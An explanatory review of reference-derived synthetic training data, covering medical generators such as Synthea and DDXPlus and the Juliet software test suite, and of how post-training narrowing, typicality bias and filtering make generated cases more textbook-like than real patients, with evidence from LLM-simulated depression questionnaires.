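# Synthetic training cases written from reference works, and the loss of atypical cases

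## What is reference-derived synthetic data, and what is an atypical case?

Reference-derived synthetic data are artificial cases that a program or a language model produces from a general description, such as a medical textbook, a clinical guideline, a statute or a catalogue of software flaws. The cases are not based on any particular patient, lawsuit or program. Developers use them to train and test AI systems where real records are private, scarce or unlabelled. The drawback is that a general description covers the usual form of a condition, and many real cases look different.

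The standard American psychiatric manual lists nine symptoms of major depression, among them low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, tiredness, feelings of worthlessness and trouble concentrating. A diagnosis requires at least five, including low mood or loss of interest. This rule allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and two patients can meet it while sharing only one symptom. Real patients do differ in this way. *The Average Patient* (2026), a study of language models that play psychiatric patients, gives the example of two people with equally severe depression. One sleeps badly and no longer enjoys anything, while the other has trouble concentrating and feels worthless. Someone writing a case from the manual alone, who wants any reader to recognise it as depression, will probably give the patient most of the nine symptoms.

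A typical case has the features that the reference lists for its category and little else. An atypical case lacks some of those features or has others that the reference does not list.

### Four ways of making a case from a reference

Some generators simulate the course of medical care. A leading one is Synthea, an open-source program that writes whole medical histories. According to MITRE's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview*, the program uses US census figures to create individuals with a realistic age, sex and race for their region, then simulates each life from birth to death or the present day. During the simulation, each person passes through disease modules, which are flow charts. Some boxes in the chart make the patient wait, for example for a number of years or until a criterion is met, and others add an entry to the record. The arrows between boxes carry logical rules or weighted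 probabilities. Module writers take the probabilities from published incidence and prevalence statistics, and the sequence of treatment from care guidelines.

How much of a disease gets into its module varies a good deal. The appendicitis module was the first, has minimal detail, and ends once the patient has had an appendectomy. The COVID-19 module follows its disease as closely as the writers could manage. MITRE warns that rarer and more complex conditions may be missing. Symptoms were an afterthought in the original design, which concentrated on visits, tests, prescriptions and payments. Al-Ars, Agba and colleagues (2024), in *NLICE*, report that the unmodified program had no statistical link between a condition and its symptoms, so that a patient who contracted a disease received every symptom on its list. (*The validity of synthetic clinical data* tested Synthea on a different matter,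 the quality of care that its patients receive.)

Al-Ars and colleagues replaced that arrangement with a sampler, which works from a table of probabilities. They took the table from SymCat, a public directory that lists 801 conditions and the probability of each associated symptom. The generator picks a condition to suit the patient's age, sex and race, then includes or omits each symptom independently, according to its listed probability. The result is a case profile, a list of features present and absent. If a disease has three listed symptoms with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, about 40% of its generated patients (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9) will have the two more common symptoms without the rarest, and one in 200 (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1) will have only the rarest. A sampler therefore produces some atypical cases, but it never produces a symptom that is missing from the table unless its designers add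 one.

The largest collection of this kind in common use is DDXPlus, with 1.3 million artificial patients. In *MTDiag*, Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) trace it to a proprietary diagnosis system and count 49 conditions and 223 symptoms and items of medical history. For rare diseases, developers usually use Orphanet, a database of rare disorders, and the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary for abnormal features. Both record how often a feature accompanies a disease, often only in words such as "very frequent". In *Simulation of undiagnosed patients with novel genetic conditions*, Alsentzer, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) used these frequencies to draw each patient's features, both present and explicitly absent. They then deleted some features at random, replaced others with vaguer terms ("long fingers" for "arachnodactyly"), and added unrelated complaints at the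 rates found in insurance claims.

Some samplers are less careful, and the tables are incomplete. *Evaluating Rare Disease Diagnostic Performance in Symptom Checkers* (2025) uses one fixed value wherever the HPO gives no frequency. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes 34,666 training cases that combine a disease's listed features with randomly chosen unrelated ones as distractors.

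A language model can write a case without a flow chart or table. A developer names a condition and asks for a case, and the model relies on what it learned in training. In *The Average Patient*, the instruction was a single line giving the severity of the disorder. The method is quick, but Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) object in *CLIMB* that it offers little control over the distribution of presentations. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) add in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* that the output depends heavily on the wording of the prompt and tends towards stereotyped phrasing. Such a prompt can also be written for law, with a statute in place of the textbook and a charge or claim in place of the disease.

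Samplers and language models can also be used together. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, sampled case profiles from Orphanet and the HPO and had GPT-4o write them up as text. In the first round they withheld the disease's name because the model could otherwise add features specific to the label and make the case "overly prototypical". In the second round they revealed the name and had the model correct anything medically unreasonable. The paper doesn't measure how much difference withholding the name made, but the precaution shows that people who build such data expect a disease's name to make a case more like the textbook description.

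Software security also has synthetic cases written from a reference work. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue that gives each type of programming flaw a number and a description. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used it to build the Juliet test suite, a large set of small artificial programs. According to NSA's *Juliet Test Suite v1.1 for C/C++ User Guide*, the agency's Center for Assured Software created the programs specifically for testing static analysis tools, which look for flaws in code without running it. Researchers have since also trained models on them. The version released by the US standards institute NIST as *Juliet Test Suite for C/C++* (2017) covers 118 CWE entries, and NIST's *Juliet C/C++ 1.3 with extra support* lists 64,099 cases.

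One entry, CWE 114 ("process control"), shows how a template works. One part of the program (the source) supplies the location of a code library, and another part (the sink) loads that library. In the flawed version, the source reads the location from the console, where an attacker could type anything. In the sound version, the programmer has written the full path into the code. The template then varies the route from source to sink. In variant 67, for example, the data travels inside a bundle of variables from a function in one file to a function in another. Combining flaws with routes produces tens of thousands of programs, but the flaw in each is still the plain example from the catalogue. Juliet is part of a larger NIST collection, which NIST (2025) says holds more than 450,000 buggy programs in five languages.

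A generator of record-derived synthetic data instead starts with real cases and rewords them, alters them or imitates their statistics. *Synthetic data in health care*, a narrative review, discusses Synthea alongside MDClone, a commercial service that converts real health records into an artificial set with comparable statistics and the same correlations between variables. Paraphrasing a real consultation, or translating it into another language and back, also produces record-derived data. Apartsin and Aperstein point out that such rewording can only vary what the original records contain. Odd combinations in those records may survive, whereas a generator that works from a reference is never given them.

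The two kinds differ in the material the generator uses. SymCat's probabilities came from hundreds of thousands of patient records, but a case sampled from SymCat is still reference-derived, because the generator uses only the averages, not the individual records.

### Why developers use them

Most accounts give privacy as the first reason for using synthetic data. Removing names from real records does not reliably protect the people in them. In 1997, Latanya Sweeney identified the record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, in a dataset without identifiers. MITRE argues that Synthea's output cannot contain real patients' data because none was used to make it. This argument is convincing when the records are generated from flow charts and tables, but weaker when they are generated by a language model, whose training text may include published case reports.

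Scarcity matters most for rare diseases, which together affect about 400 million people, though many have hardly any published cases. Chen and colleagues found that their 49,170 real case reports covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. Adding 104,666 generated cases raised coverage to 32.84%. Data on ordinary consultations is also scarce. The carefully annotated collections that Apartsin and Aperstein reviewed each contain from tens to a few hundred primary care encounters.

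Generated cases also come with labels. A developer who needs patient messages labeled by urgency can choose the urgency first and have a model write a message to match, instead of paying experts to label the messages afterwards. The description of each Juliet program likewise includes its type of flaw. But the label only records what the generator started from. If the model is asked for an urgent message and writes one that sounds routine, the label and the text disagree, and people may not notice.

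Finally, a developer can specify which cases to generate. Kesmen and colleagues generated equal numbers of patients with one, two, three and four conditions to test how diagnosis suffers as conditions multiply. In *SYNRARE*, Truong and Röttger (2026) built a graphical tool on top of Synthea for generating rare-disease patients who differ from patients with common diseases by a chosen amount. Alsentzer and colleagues simulated 20 patients for each of 2,134 genetic disorders. Their simulated patients had 2,401 different causal genes, compared with 231 among the real patients they used for comparison, who came from a national network for undiagnosed diseases. This range is a serious advantage of generated data, since no hospital can supply it. But the developer has to know which cases to request, and references are much better at listing diseases than at listing the atypical ways a disease can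 present.

### Four kinds of unusual case

The tail of a distribution is all its infrequent cases taken together, and cases can be infrequent for different reasons. Discussions of "edge cases" or "the long tail" often don't distinguish between rare conditions, atypical presentations, comorbid cases and adversarial inputs. Doctors have long distinguished between some of these. Kostopoulou, Delaney and Munro (2008), in *Diagnostic difficulty and error in primary care*, reviewed studies of misdiagnosis and listed atypical presentation, very low prevalence and the presence of other illnesses as separate sources of difficulty.

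A rare condition is one that few people have, but its patients may look exactly as the reference describes. Generated data can help with rare conditions because a program can write a thousand cases of a disease as easily as one. However, those cases may not differ from each other as real patients would.

*Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful definition of atypical presentation, adapted from the 2008 review. Atypical presentations "have a shortage of prototypical features". A feature is prototypical if patients with the disease have it most often, if it belongs to the advanced stage of the disease, or if medical textbooks commonly list it. An atypical presentation may also include features with unexpected values. Two physicians used this definition to sort 25 published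 Japanese cases of common diseases into four grades, with a third to settle disagreements. The most atypical grade included a 45-year-old man with appendicitis and a 60-year-old man with acute aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery.

The three tests for a prototypical feature can disagree. A symptom may appear in every textbook and still be absent in many patients. *The Average Patient* compared simulated patients with people in an American health survey who had the same total scores on a nine-item depression questionnaire, and only about a quarter of those people reported all nine symptoms, the complete textbook case. "Atypical" here therefore means far from the reference, and such cases are not always rare. A generator that omits them may omit a large share of ordinary patients.

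Comorbid cases, in which a patient has two or more conditions at once, are also common. Kesmen and colleagues cite a figure of more than half of people aged 65 and over. Even if each condition presents as its textbook chapter describes, the patient matches neither chapter, because each chapter omits the signs of the other disease. Every DDXPlus patient has a single condition, so Kesmen and colleagues had to build comorbid patients by merging records. They kept any symptom that appeared in either record, took the higher value where severity differed, and started again where the records contradicted each other. Merging records this way cannot produce a patient in whom one disease, or its treatment, hides the signs of another. The legal counterpart is a dispute that raises several offences, claims or defences that a statute treats in separate sections.

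An adversarial input is different again, because somebody has designed it to make the model misjudge it. *The Average Patient* draws on an experiment in which 39 uninjured students feigned post-traumatic symptoms on a questionnaire. The experimenters had told them that an injury would earn them a tuition deduction to which they were not entitled, and that "no one would ever find out". The same answers would be adversarial if given to a diagnostic model. They did not look odd. The feigners answered "not at all" about 0.9 times as often as injured students with the same total scores, and a statistical classifier failed to tell the two groups apart, though the small sample made this a weak test. A well-disguised case lies near the middle of the distribution, so more varied training data will not necessarily help a model detect it. An attacker who learns how the model detects such cases can also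 change the disguise.

### The two claims at issue

The worry about reference-derived data involves one claim about the data and another about models. The first is that atypical, comorbid and adversarial cases are missing from the generated data, or much rarer than in life. Some researchers already work on this assumption. Chouayfati and colleagues, for example, combined DDXPlus with real emergency records and published case reports, and relied on the case reports for rare and atypical patients. Testing the first claim requires comparing generated and real cases of the same condition.

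The claim about models is that a downstream model, one trained on generated cases, fails on the cases its training data left out. This is not necessarily true, because the model may have learned about unusual patients from other text before it saw any generated case, or its developers may have mixed in real records. Failure on atypical patients would not prove the claim either, because such patients are hard to diagnose in general. Human doctors miss some of these diagnoses, and Shikino and colleagues found that ChatGPT, a general-purpose system, also did worse as cases became more atypical. A fair test would be to train one model on generated cases and a similar model on real ones, then try both on real atypical patients. Few studies come close to this. Most of those that Apartsin and Aperstein surveyed tested their models on more generated cases, which are likely to have the same gaps as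 the training data.

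## How do unusual cases get lost between the reference and the data?

Unusual cases can be lost at three points between a reference and a training set. The people who write the reference reduce many patients to one description. The generator tends to produce the most probable version of that description. Reviewers and automatic filters then discard cases that look wrong. These losses accumulate, even though each step is reasonable in itself. A textbook that described every patient would be useless, and filters do catch real errors.

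### The reference compresses

Suppose a disease has five listed features, each present in 70% of patients. If the features occur independently, 17% of patients have all five (0.7⁵), 36% have four, and 47% have three or fewer. A generator that copies the list gives every synthetic patient all five, so 83% of real patients have no counterpart in the data.

The generator would need to know the 70% figure to get the mix right, but references often omit such figures or replace them with words. In the HPO, "very frequent" means anything from 80% to 99% of patients. If a disease had five independent features, about a third of patients would have all five if each feature occurred in 80% of patients, compared with about 95% if each occurred in 99%.

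Even a table of exact frequencies doesn't show how often features occur together. Suppose two features each occur in 70% of patients. If they are independent, 49% of patients have both and 9% have neither. If a single process causes both, 70% might have both and 30% neither, or 40% might have both while everyone else has exactly one. All three populations fit the same table. With five features at 70%, anywhere from 0% to 70% of patients could have all five.

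Independent sampling, which Al-Ars and colleagues used with the SymCat table, restores variety but not realistic combinations of symptoms. It separates symptoms that nearly always occur together and combines symptoms that rarely do. Lyme disease, for instance, often causes a spreading rash within weeks of the tick bite and swollen joints months later. A sampler that treats the two as independent will generate many patients who have both at once.

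Comorbid cases disappear because references usually have one chapter per disease. A program that writes cases chapter by chapter will produce only patients with a single disease, no matter how many cases it writes. If one condition affects 20% of older people, one in five older patients with an unrelated condition also has the first, but no patient in the generated data has both.

Writing cases for each combination of diseases by hand soon becomes unmanageable. The 49 conditions in DDXPlus form 1,176 pairs and 18,424 sets of three, and SymCat's 801 conditions form 320,400 pairs. Few of these combinations have their own chapter in a reference work. Drawing each patient's diseases independently would produce too few patients with diseases that share a cause, because such diseases occur together more often than chance would predict. Synthea generates patients with several diseases, but one disease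 changes the course of another only if a module's writer included that interaction.

### The generator favours the probable version

A language model's training text covers far more patients, including many unusual ones, than any single reference does, so the model could in principle put back some of the variety that the reference left out. But if it always chose the most probable value for each of the five features, it would choose "present" every time, just as if it had copied the list.

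Models don't usually work that rigidly, since they pick words partly at random. How strongly they favour probable words depends on their training. Developers first train a base model to predict ordinary text. In post-training they turn it into an assistant, usually by training it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then adjusting it towards answers that human raters prefer.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the narrowing to those raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters show this typicality bias, rewarding familiarity as well as quality, tuning on their ratings will make the model's output more typical, even if the tuning itself works perfectly. The effect can be derived in a few lines.

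Let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives to a response y. Because the base model learned from a vast amount of ordinary text, p(y) serves as a measure of how familiar the response is. The reward that raters give is then

reward(y) = quality(y) + α · log p(y)

where α is the weight they put on familiarity. Tuning looks for a new distribution q that earns a high average reward, minus a penalty of β times the divergence of q from p. The penalty keeps the tuned model close to the base model. This problem has a well-known solution:

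q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(reward(y)/β)

Substituting the reward turns the familiarity term into an extra power of p(y):

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality(y)/β)

If several responses are equally good, the quality factor cancels. The tuned model then samples from the base distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β, which is above one whenever raters reward familiarity. A request for "a patient with appendicitis" comes close to this situation, because many different patients would be acceptable answers.

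Suppose α equals β, so that the power is 2. If a base model splits 90/10 between two equally good versions of a case, the squares are 0.81 and 0.01, which rescale to about 99/1. A version with a probability of one in 100 falls to about one in 9,800. In the five-feature disease, if the base model matched the real frequency and gave each feature to 70% of patients, the tuned model would give it to 84%. The share of patients with all five features would rise from 17% to 43%, and the share with three or fewer would fall from 47% to 17%.

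The main evidence for the bias in *Verbalized Sampling* comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. For each standard deviation of difference in probability, the odds of the more probable answer being rated more helpful rose by a factor of 1.42 or 1.47, depending on which of two base models was used to calculate the probabilities. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65. In a broader check with five base models and four preference datasets, the models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This check is weaker because it didn't hold quality fixed and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one dataset.

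The HelpSteer result is good evidence that α is above zero, though equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more probable. The result doesn't establish the size of the power. The estimates of α use the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so the estimates can't be plugged directly into the formula. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure the power in a tuned model, so the power of 2 is only an illustration.

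Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) demonstrate this more directly in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, one answer per call. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls, and when they told it not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52%. A developer who puts "present in 70% of patients" into a prompt and asks for one patient at a time may therefore get the feature in nearly every patient.

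### Where in training the narrowing arises

Variety starts to fall before preference tuning begins, so raters' taste can't be the whole explanation. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They measured the gap between the requested and actual distributions on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The gap was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference tuning, and 0.442 after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The gap also grew, from 0.20 to 0.45, in a Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning.

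Post-training seems to worsen a weakness in sampling that base models already have. More training does not by itself cause the decline. A Qwen model that received trillions of additional tokens, mostly code, sampled about as well as its base model (0.168 against 0.203), while the instruction-tuned version did worse (0.540). All three base models that Jang and colleagues tested also failed on the two more complicated distributions.

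In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers to each prompt from three versions of a later model, Olmo 3, across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version learned from the written-out reasoning of two other models. The "Instruct" version started from the fine-tuned Think model and then learned from a broader mix of examples. The "RL-Zero" version skipped supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

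| Version of Olmo 3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | 93% |

*Share of the base model's variety of meaning that remained after each stage, averaged over 15 tasks.*

Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, when it was trained to imitate only two teachers. Instruct lost much more than Think in preference tuning, partly because it had more variety left. When variety disappears therefore seems to depend on the training data as well as the method, though the comparison is imperfect because Instruct began as a partly collapsed model.

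Some loss of variety is desirable. Karouzos and colleagues separated the disappearance of wrong answers from narrowing among correct ones, which made up 83% of the loss on a test of following instructions but only 38% on a programming test. Likewise, a generator that stops writing impossible patient cases has improved, even though its output varies less.

Their results also show how narrowing can go unnoticed. In story writing, Think's wording was more than three times as varied as the base model's (0.80 against 0.23 on their scale), but its meaning was less varied (0.20 against 0.54). Generated patients could likewise differ in name, job and phrasing but all have the same illness in the same form.

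Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, attribute the loss of variety after post-training to narrow fine-tuning data. They had Qwen and Llama models of several sizes write stories, then compared the locations, genres, main characters and other attributes. Among base models, larger ones wrote more varied stories than smaller ones. After post-training, larger models generally wrote less varied stories than smaller ones, apparently because they fit the limited set of example answers more closely. In the researchers' own training runs, adding more such examples reduced variety further. Researchers can occasionally trace a cliché to its source. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, cite work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse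 to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Typicality bias is one of several causes. Supervised fine-tuning can narrow the range of a model's answers before raters compare any of them, and preference tuning can then narrow it further.

### Is narrowing inherent?

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that models can be either less or more varied than the population they are compared with. They divide how often two independent answers from a model match by how often two answers from the target population match. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as varied as the population, and a ratio of 2 means that it has half as many effective choices. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four instruction-tuned models they tested were too narrow, with median ratios from 1.61 to 2.92. On programming problems, where they compared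 program structure instead of looking for exact matches, both Qwen models were more varied than the human programmers, one with a ratio of 0.74.

They then fine-tuned the models on real human answers. With more than roughly 3,000 survey examples, the median ratio for every model on every survey was within 10% of 1. The programming results also moved towards 1, including those that started out too varied. This is expected because the difference between the two matching probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution is from the target. As a model learns the target well, its variety has to approach the target's. With too few examples, though, fine-tuning can move the ratio away from 1. One Qwen model that started near the human level rose to 2.22 on an American survey before recovering.

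Springer and colleagues, by contrast, found that more fine-tuning examples meant less variety. This is probably because the two studies used different kinds of examples. Springer and colleagues used a limited range of model answers, while Skobelev and colleagues used answers from the population they wanted to imitate. In both studies the model moved towards its training data. Narrowing is therefore avoidable, but avoiding it this way takes a few thousand real and varied cases, which a developer who turns to a textbook because records are private or scarce may not have.

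*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also treats narrowing as a mismatch with a reference distribution, the range of outputs a model ought to produce. For a medical generator, the obvious reference is the range of real patients. Without records of those patients, a developer can see that the generated cases are alike but cannot tell whether they are more alike than real cases.

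Unusual outputs can remain after narrowing. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated over 1.1 million poems with 16 models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, yet even the model with the smallest rhyming vocabulary rhymed 3,794 different words. The models had large vocabularies but mostly used a small part of them. Counting each word once per poem, the most frequent 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of word occurrences, compared with about 25% in a collection of published human poems. The comparison is rough because that collection has only 1,442 poems and a different mix of forms.

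Even if a tuned model can still produce an unusual case, that is little help to someone who generates a modest number of cases. For the version of a case that fell from one in 100 to one in 9,800, a thousand draws from the base model would contain about ten examples, while a thousand from the tuned model would have only about a 10% chance of containing any.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities as it chooses each token, is a poor way to restore the variety lost in post-training. It would largely work if post-training only raised probabilities to a power. But across 14 models, a few valid continuations took most of the probability, and the remaining valid ones were mixed in with invalid ones. Raising the temperature therefore brought in nonsense along with the missing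 variety. Cutting off the improbable tokens removed the nonsense but also many valid options. These losses compound over a long text. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each of 20 points, only about 12% of the valid texts remain reachable.

### Reviewers and filters discard what looks wrong

Developers check generated cases for mistakes, and a genuine atypical case can look much like one. Appendicitis without abdominal pain might be a rare but real presentation, or the model might have omitted the pain by mistake. A reviewer with only the textbook to go by will probably reject the case or add the missing symptom. Chen and colleagues' second round, in which GPT-4o corrected anything medically unreasonable, carries this risk.

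Some automatic checks select for typical cases by design. Suppose a developer asks a second model to diagnose each generated case and keeps only those whose diagnosis matches the label. This removes cases in which the generator described the wrong disease, but it also removes any case the second model finds hard, and these are disproportionately atypical. In the five-feature example, cases with three or fewer features had already fallen from 47% to 17% of the data. If the check rejected half of them and accepted everything else, their share would fall to just under 10%.

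These rejection rates are invented, and the evidence on real filters comes mainly from pictures and stories rather than patients. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, studied automatic scores that developers use to evaluate image generators and filter their output. For each description, they made a correct image of an unusual member of the category, such as a penguin for "bird", and an image of a familiar member, such as a robin, with one detail of the scene wrong. Widely used scores frequently ranked the familiar, wrong image at least as high as the correct one, while people's judgments followed the description more closely. A medical filter with the same fault would accept a textbook case containing a clear error and reject an accurate atypical one.

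A filter that is itself a language model may favour text that it finds easy to predict. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines why model judges favour answers from their own model family. Adjusting for how probable each answer was to the judge reduced the measured family preference by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because judges could find text from their own family easier to predict but favour it for some other reason. Still, the result is a reason for caution when the same model family writes and checks the cases.

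Post-training does not seem to make this preference much stronger. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of small models write short stories and judge each other's at every stage of training. Training made the stories clearly more predictable, but the judges' estimated preference for the more predictable of two stories never grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten story prompts, the study could not rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most. Only one family's base model already leaned slightly towards predictable stories. Language-model filters may therefore remove only a modest number of cases through a general preference for predictable text, but a check that compares each case with the textbook could remove far more.

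## How far do generated patients differ from real ones?

To measure what a generator loses, researchers need symptom-by-symptom records of real patients with the same condition. Such records exist for depression and anxiety because American health surveys have given standard questionnaires to tens of thousands of adults and published the individual answers. *The Average Patient* uses these answers to test patients simulated by 17 language models. The evidence on physical illness is older and more limited, and much of it comes from a 2019 check of Synthea.

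### Patients with the same total score

The main questionnaire, the PHQ-9, covers nine symptoms of depression. People report how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. A total of 5 to 9 counts as mild depression, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe, and 20 or more as severe.

Patients with the same total can have very different symptoms. One person with a total of 9 has all nine symptoms on several days, while another has three symptoms nearly every day and none of the others. *The Average Patient* measures the distance between two people by adding up the differences between their answers. The distance here is 12, because the two people differ by two points on each of three symptoms and by one point on each of the other six. The average distance between people with the same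 total shows how varied a group is.

Matching people by total score matters because models also get severity wrong. If a model's patients were more ill than the people in the survey, they would have more symptoms for that reason alone. Comparing a simulated patient who scores 17 only with real people who score 17 removes this effect, so any remaining difference must be in how the score is divided among symptoms.

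Each model received a one-line description of a person with mild, moderate, moderately severe or severe depression and filled in the form as that person. The researchers ran 50 trials for each severity, shuffling the questions each time, and then another 50 with a warning that such questionnaires contain checks for exaggeration.

### The information budget and the average patient

Two simulated patients can differ for only two reasons: their prompts differed, or the model answered the same prompt differently by chance. *The Average Patient* turns this into an upper limit, which it calls an information budget:

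H(answers) ≤ I(prompt; answers) + Σ H(single answer | prompt)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. One bit distinguishes two equally likely possibilities, two bits distinguish four, and three bits distinguish eight. The term I is the amount of information that passes from the prompt into the answers, and the sum is the total randomness left in each answer once the prompt is known.

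A prompt that names one of four severities carries at most 2 bits of information, so nearly all the variety in the answers has to come from chance. A question with four equally likely answers has 2 bits of entropy, but the models averaged only 0.29 to 0.73 bits per question, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real people with the same totals. Over nine questions, the models' randomness is equivalent to at most 6 to 97 equally likely answer sheets per prompt. The equivalent figure for real people is roughly 1,300 to 12,500.

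A longer prompt raises the limit, but the extra information helps only if it affects the symptoms. A set of 400 different client descriptions carries up to 8.6 bits, enough to give every client a different answer sheet. That information is unused if the model generates the same nine symptoms at the same level whatever the client's job and family history.

The budget doesn't determine which patient a model will produce, so the researchers propose an average-patient hypothesis. It holds that a model given only the condition and its severity answers each question at the level typical for that condition and severity. Every question on the PHQ-9 concerns a core symptom of depression, so a mildly depressed patient should answer 1 throughout, a moderately depressed patient 2, and a severely depressed patient 3. The totals would be 9, 18 and 27, which would put the moderate patient above the moderate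 band.

The actual median totals were 12 for mild depression, 17 for moderate and 25 for severe, so the hypothesis works well for moderate depression, fairly well for severe and badly for mild. One possible reason is that models treat "mild depression" as a diagnosis, which usually requires a total of at least 10. However, when the researchers gave two models only a description of mild effects on daily life, 94% and 98% of their forms still exceeded the mild band.

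For ten models, the researchers could also see the probability of each answer. The predicted level was the most likely answer to between 63% and 85% of questions, compared with 48% to 56% among real people. The hypothesis is therefore a useful approximation, though models distinguish between symptoms to some extent.

### Too many symptoms, too few combinations

Among patients with PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, each model's patients answered "not at all" to at most 4.5% of questions, compared with 10% to 15% for real people. At least 99% of each model's patients had all of the first eight symptoms (the ninth is suicidal thoughts), compared with about half of the real people. Two real people differed from each other 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two patients from the same model did.

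The researchers repeated the comparison with eight other sets of real respondents, whose questionnaires covered depression, anxiety, distress, physical complaints, obsessions, trauma and eating disorders. Wherever there were enough data for an estimate, every model's patients varied less than real people, by a factor of 1.5 to 11.

In one of the nine samples, 2,359 older adults in rural China who were entering a trial of depression care resembled the textbook less than American survey respondents did, even though most people who answer a health survey are not psychiatric patients. Only 2.5% of the trial patients had all nine symptoms, compared with 5.0% of the survey respondents with the same totals. The models' patients were 3.2 to 8.2 times less varied than the trial patients.

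On the questionnaires about physical complaints and obsessions, by contrast, the models tended to leave out symptoms that few people would think of as central to the disorder. Only 21% of simulated patients reported fainting spells, compared with 76% of real people with the same total scores. Pain during intercourse and hoarding were also too rare, while most other symptoms were too common. We would expect this pattern if a model sets the typical level of an unusual symptom at zero. The same process can thus add expected symptoms that a patient would lack and remove unexpected ones that the patient would have.

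The combinations of symptoms were wrong too. Among real people with the same total, those who sleep badly also tend to be tired. This link was weaker or absent in the answers of all 17 models. The researchers also measured how closely the whole pattern of such links matched that of the survey population, with 1 as a perfect match. Real samples of the same size scored 0.53 to 0.77, and the models scored 0.13 to 0.61. When the researchers changed the models' answers at random until they were as varied as real people's, the scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.12. Random changes, like independent sampling, restore variety but make the combinations of symptoms less realistic.

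### Simulated patients and people who feign

*The Average Patient* uses a method that clinical psychologists use to study imitation, which is to ask healthy people to fake a disorder. Students who feigned an injury for a tuition deduction answered "not at all" nearly as often as injured students with the same total scores. Models playing an injured student gave that answer at most 0.37 times as often as the injured students. Students with no clinical training gave a more realistic mix of present and absent symptoms than any of the models.

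The researchers also asked the models to play the feigning student. Fifteen of the 17 had higher totals and a larger share of "extremely" answers than when they played genuine patients. The human feigners did neither. A developer who asks a model for examples of malingering may therefore get exaggerated cases that are easier to detect than real malingering, but this evidence comes from a single small study.

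Existing tests for faking would probably not detect the simulated patients. One index, which counts extreme answers to questions that real patients rarely answer that way, flagged no simulated patients from 14 of the 17 models. The simulated patients instead report nearly every symptom at a middling level, which is also unusual.

### Prompts, personas and larger models

Seven of the models also answered the PHQ-9 with richer prompts. Two of these prompts used published personas from TalkDep, a set of 12 detailed patient descriptions written with clinical psychologists, and CACTUS, a collection of counselling intake forms.

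| Information in the prompt | Variety as a share of real people's |
|---|---|
| Severity only | 16% |
| Severity and a short biography | 23% |
| Severity and a reminder that people differ | 29% |
| A target total instead of a severity | 35% |
| CACTUS intake form | 39% |
| TalkDep persona | 41% |
| Five real answer sheets as examples | 48% |

*Median of seven models, compared with real people who have the same PHQ-9 totals.*

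The reminder told the model that most depressed people have some of these problems "not at all", and instructed it to answer as one specific person rather than as an average. Among patients with totals from 15 to 24, the median share of "not at all" answers to the first eight questions rose from 0.0% to 0.1%, compared with 9.9% for real people. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro changed much, reaching 6.5%.

The biography helped little, probably because it gave a name, age, occupation and source of stress but no symptoms. Each TalkDep persona, by contrast, lists four key symptoms. With the three mildest personas, the models reported few symptoms beyond those four, whereas real people with such low totals had other symptoms more often. With personas of moderate severity or above, the models reported unlisted symptoms about as often as real people did, or more often.

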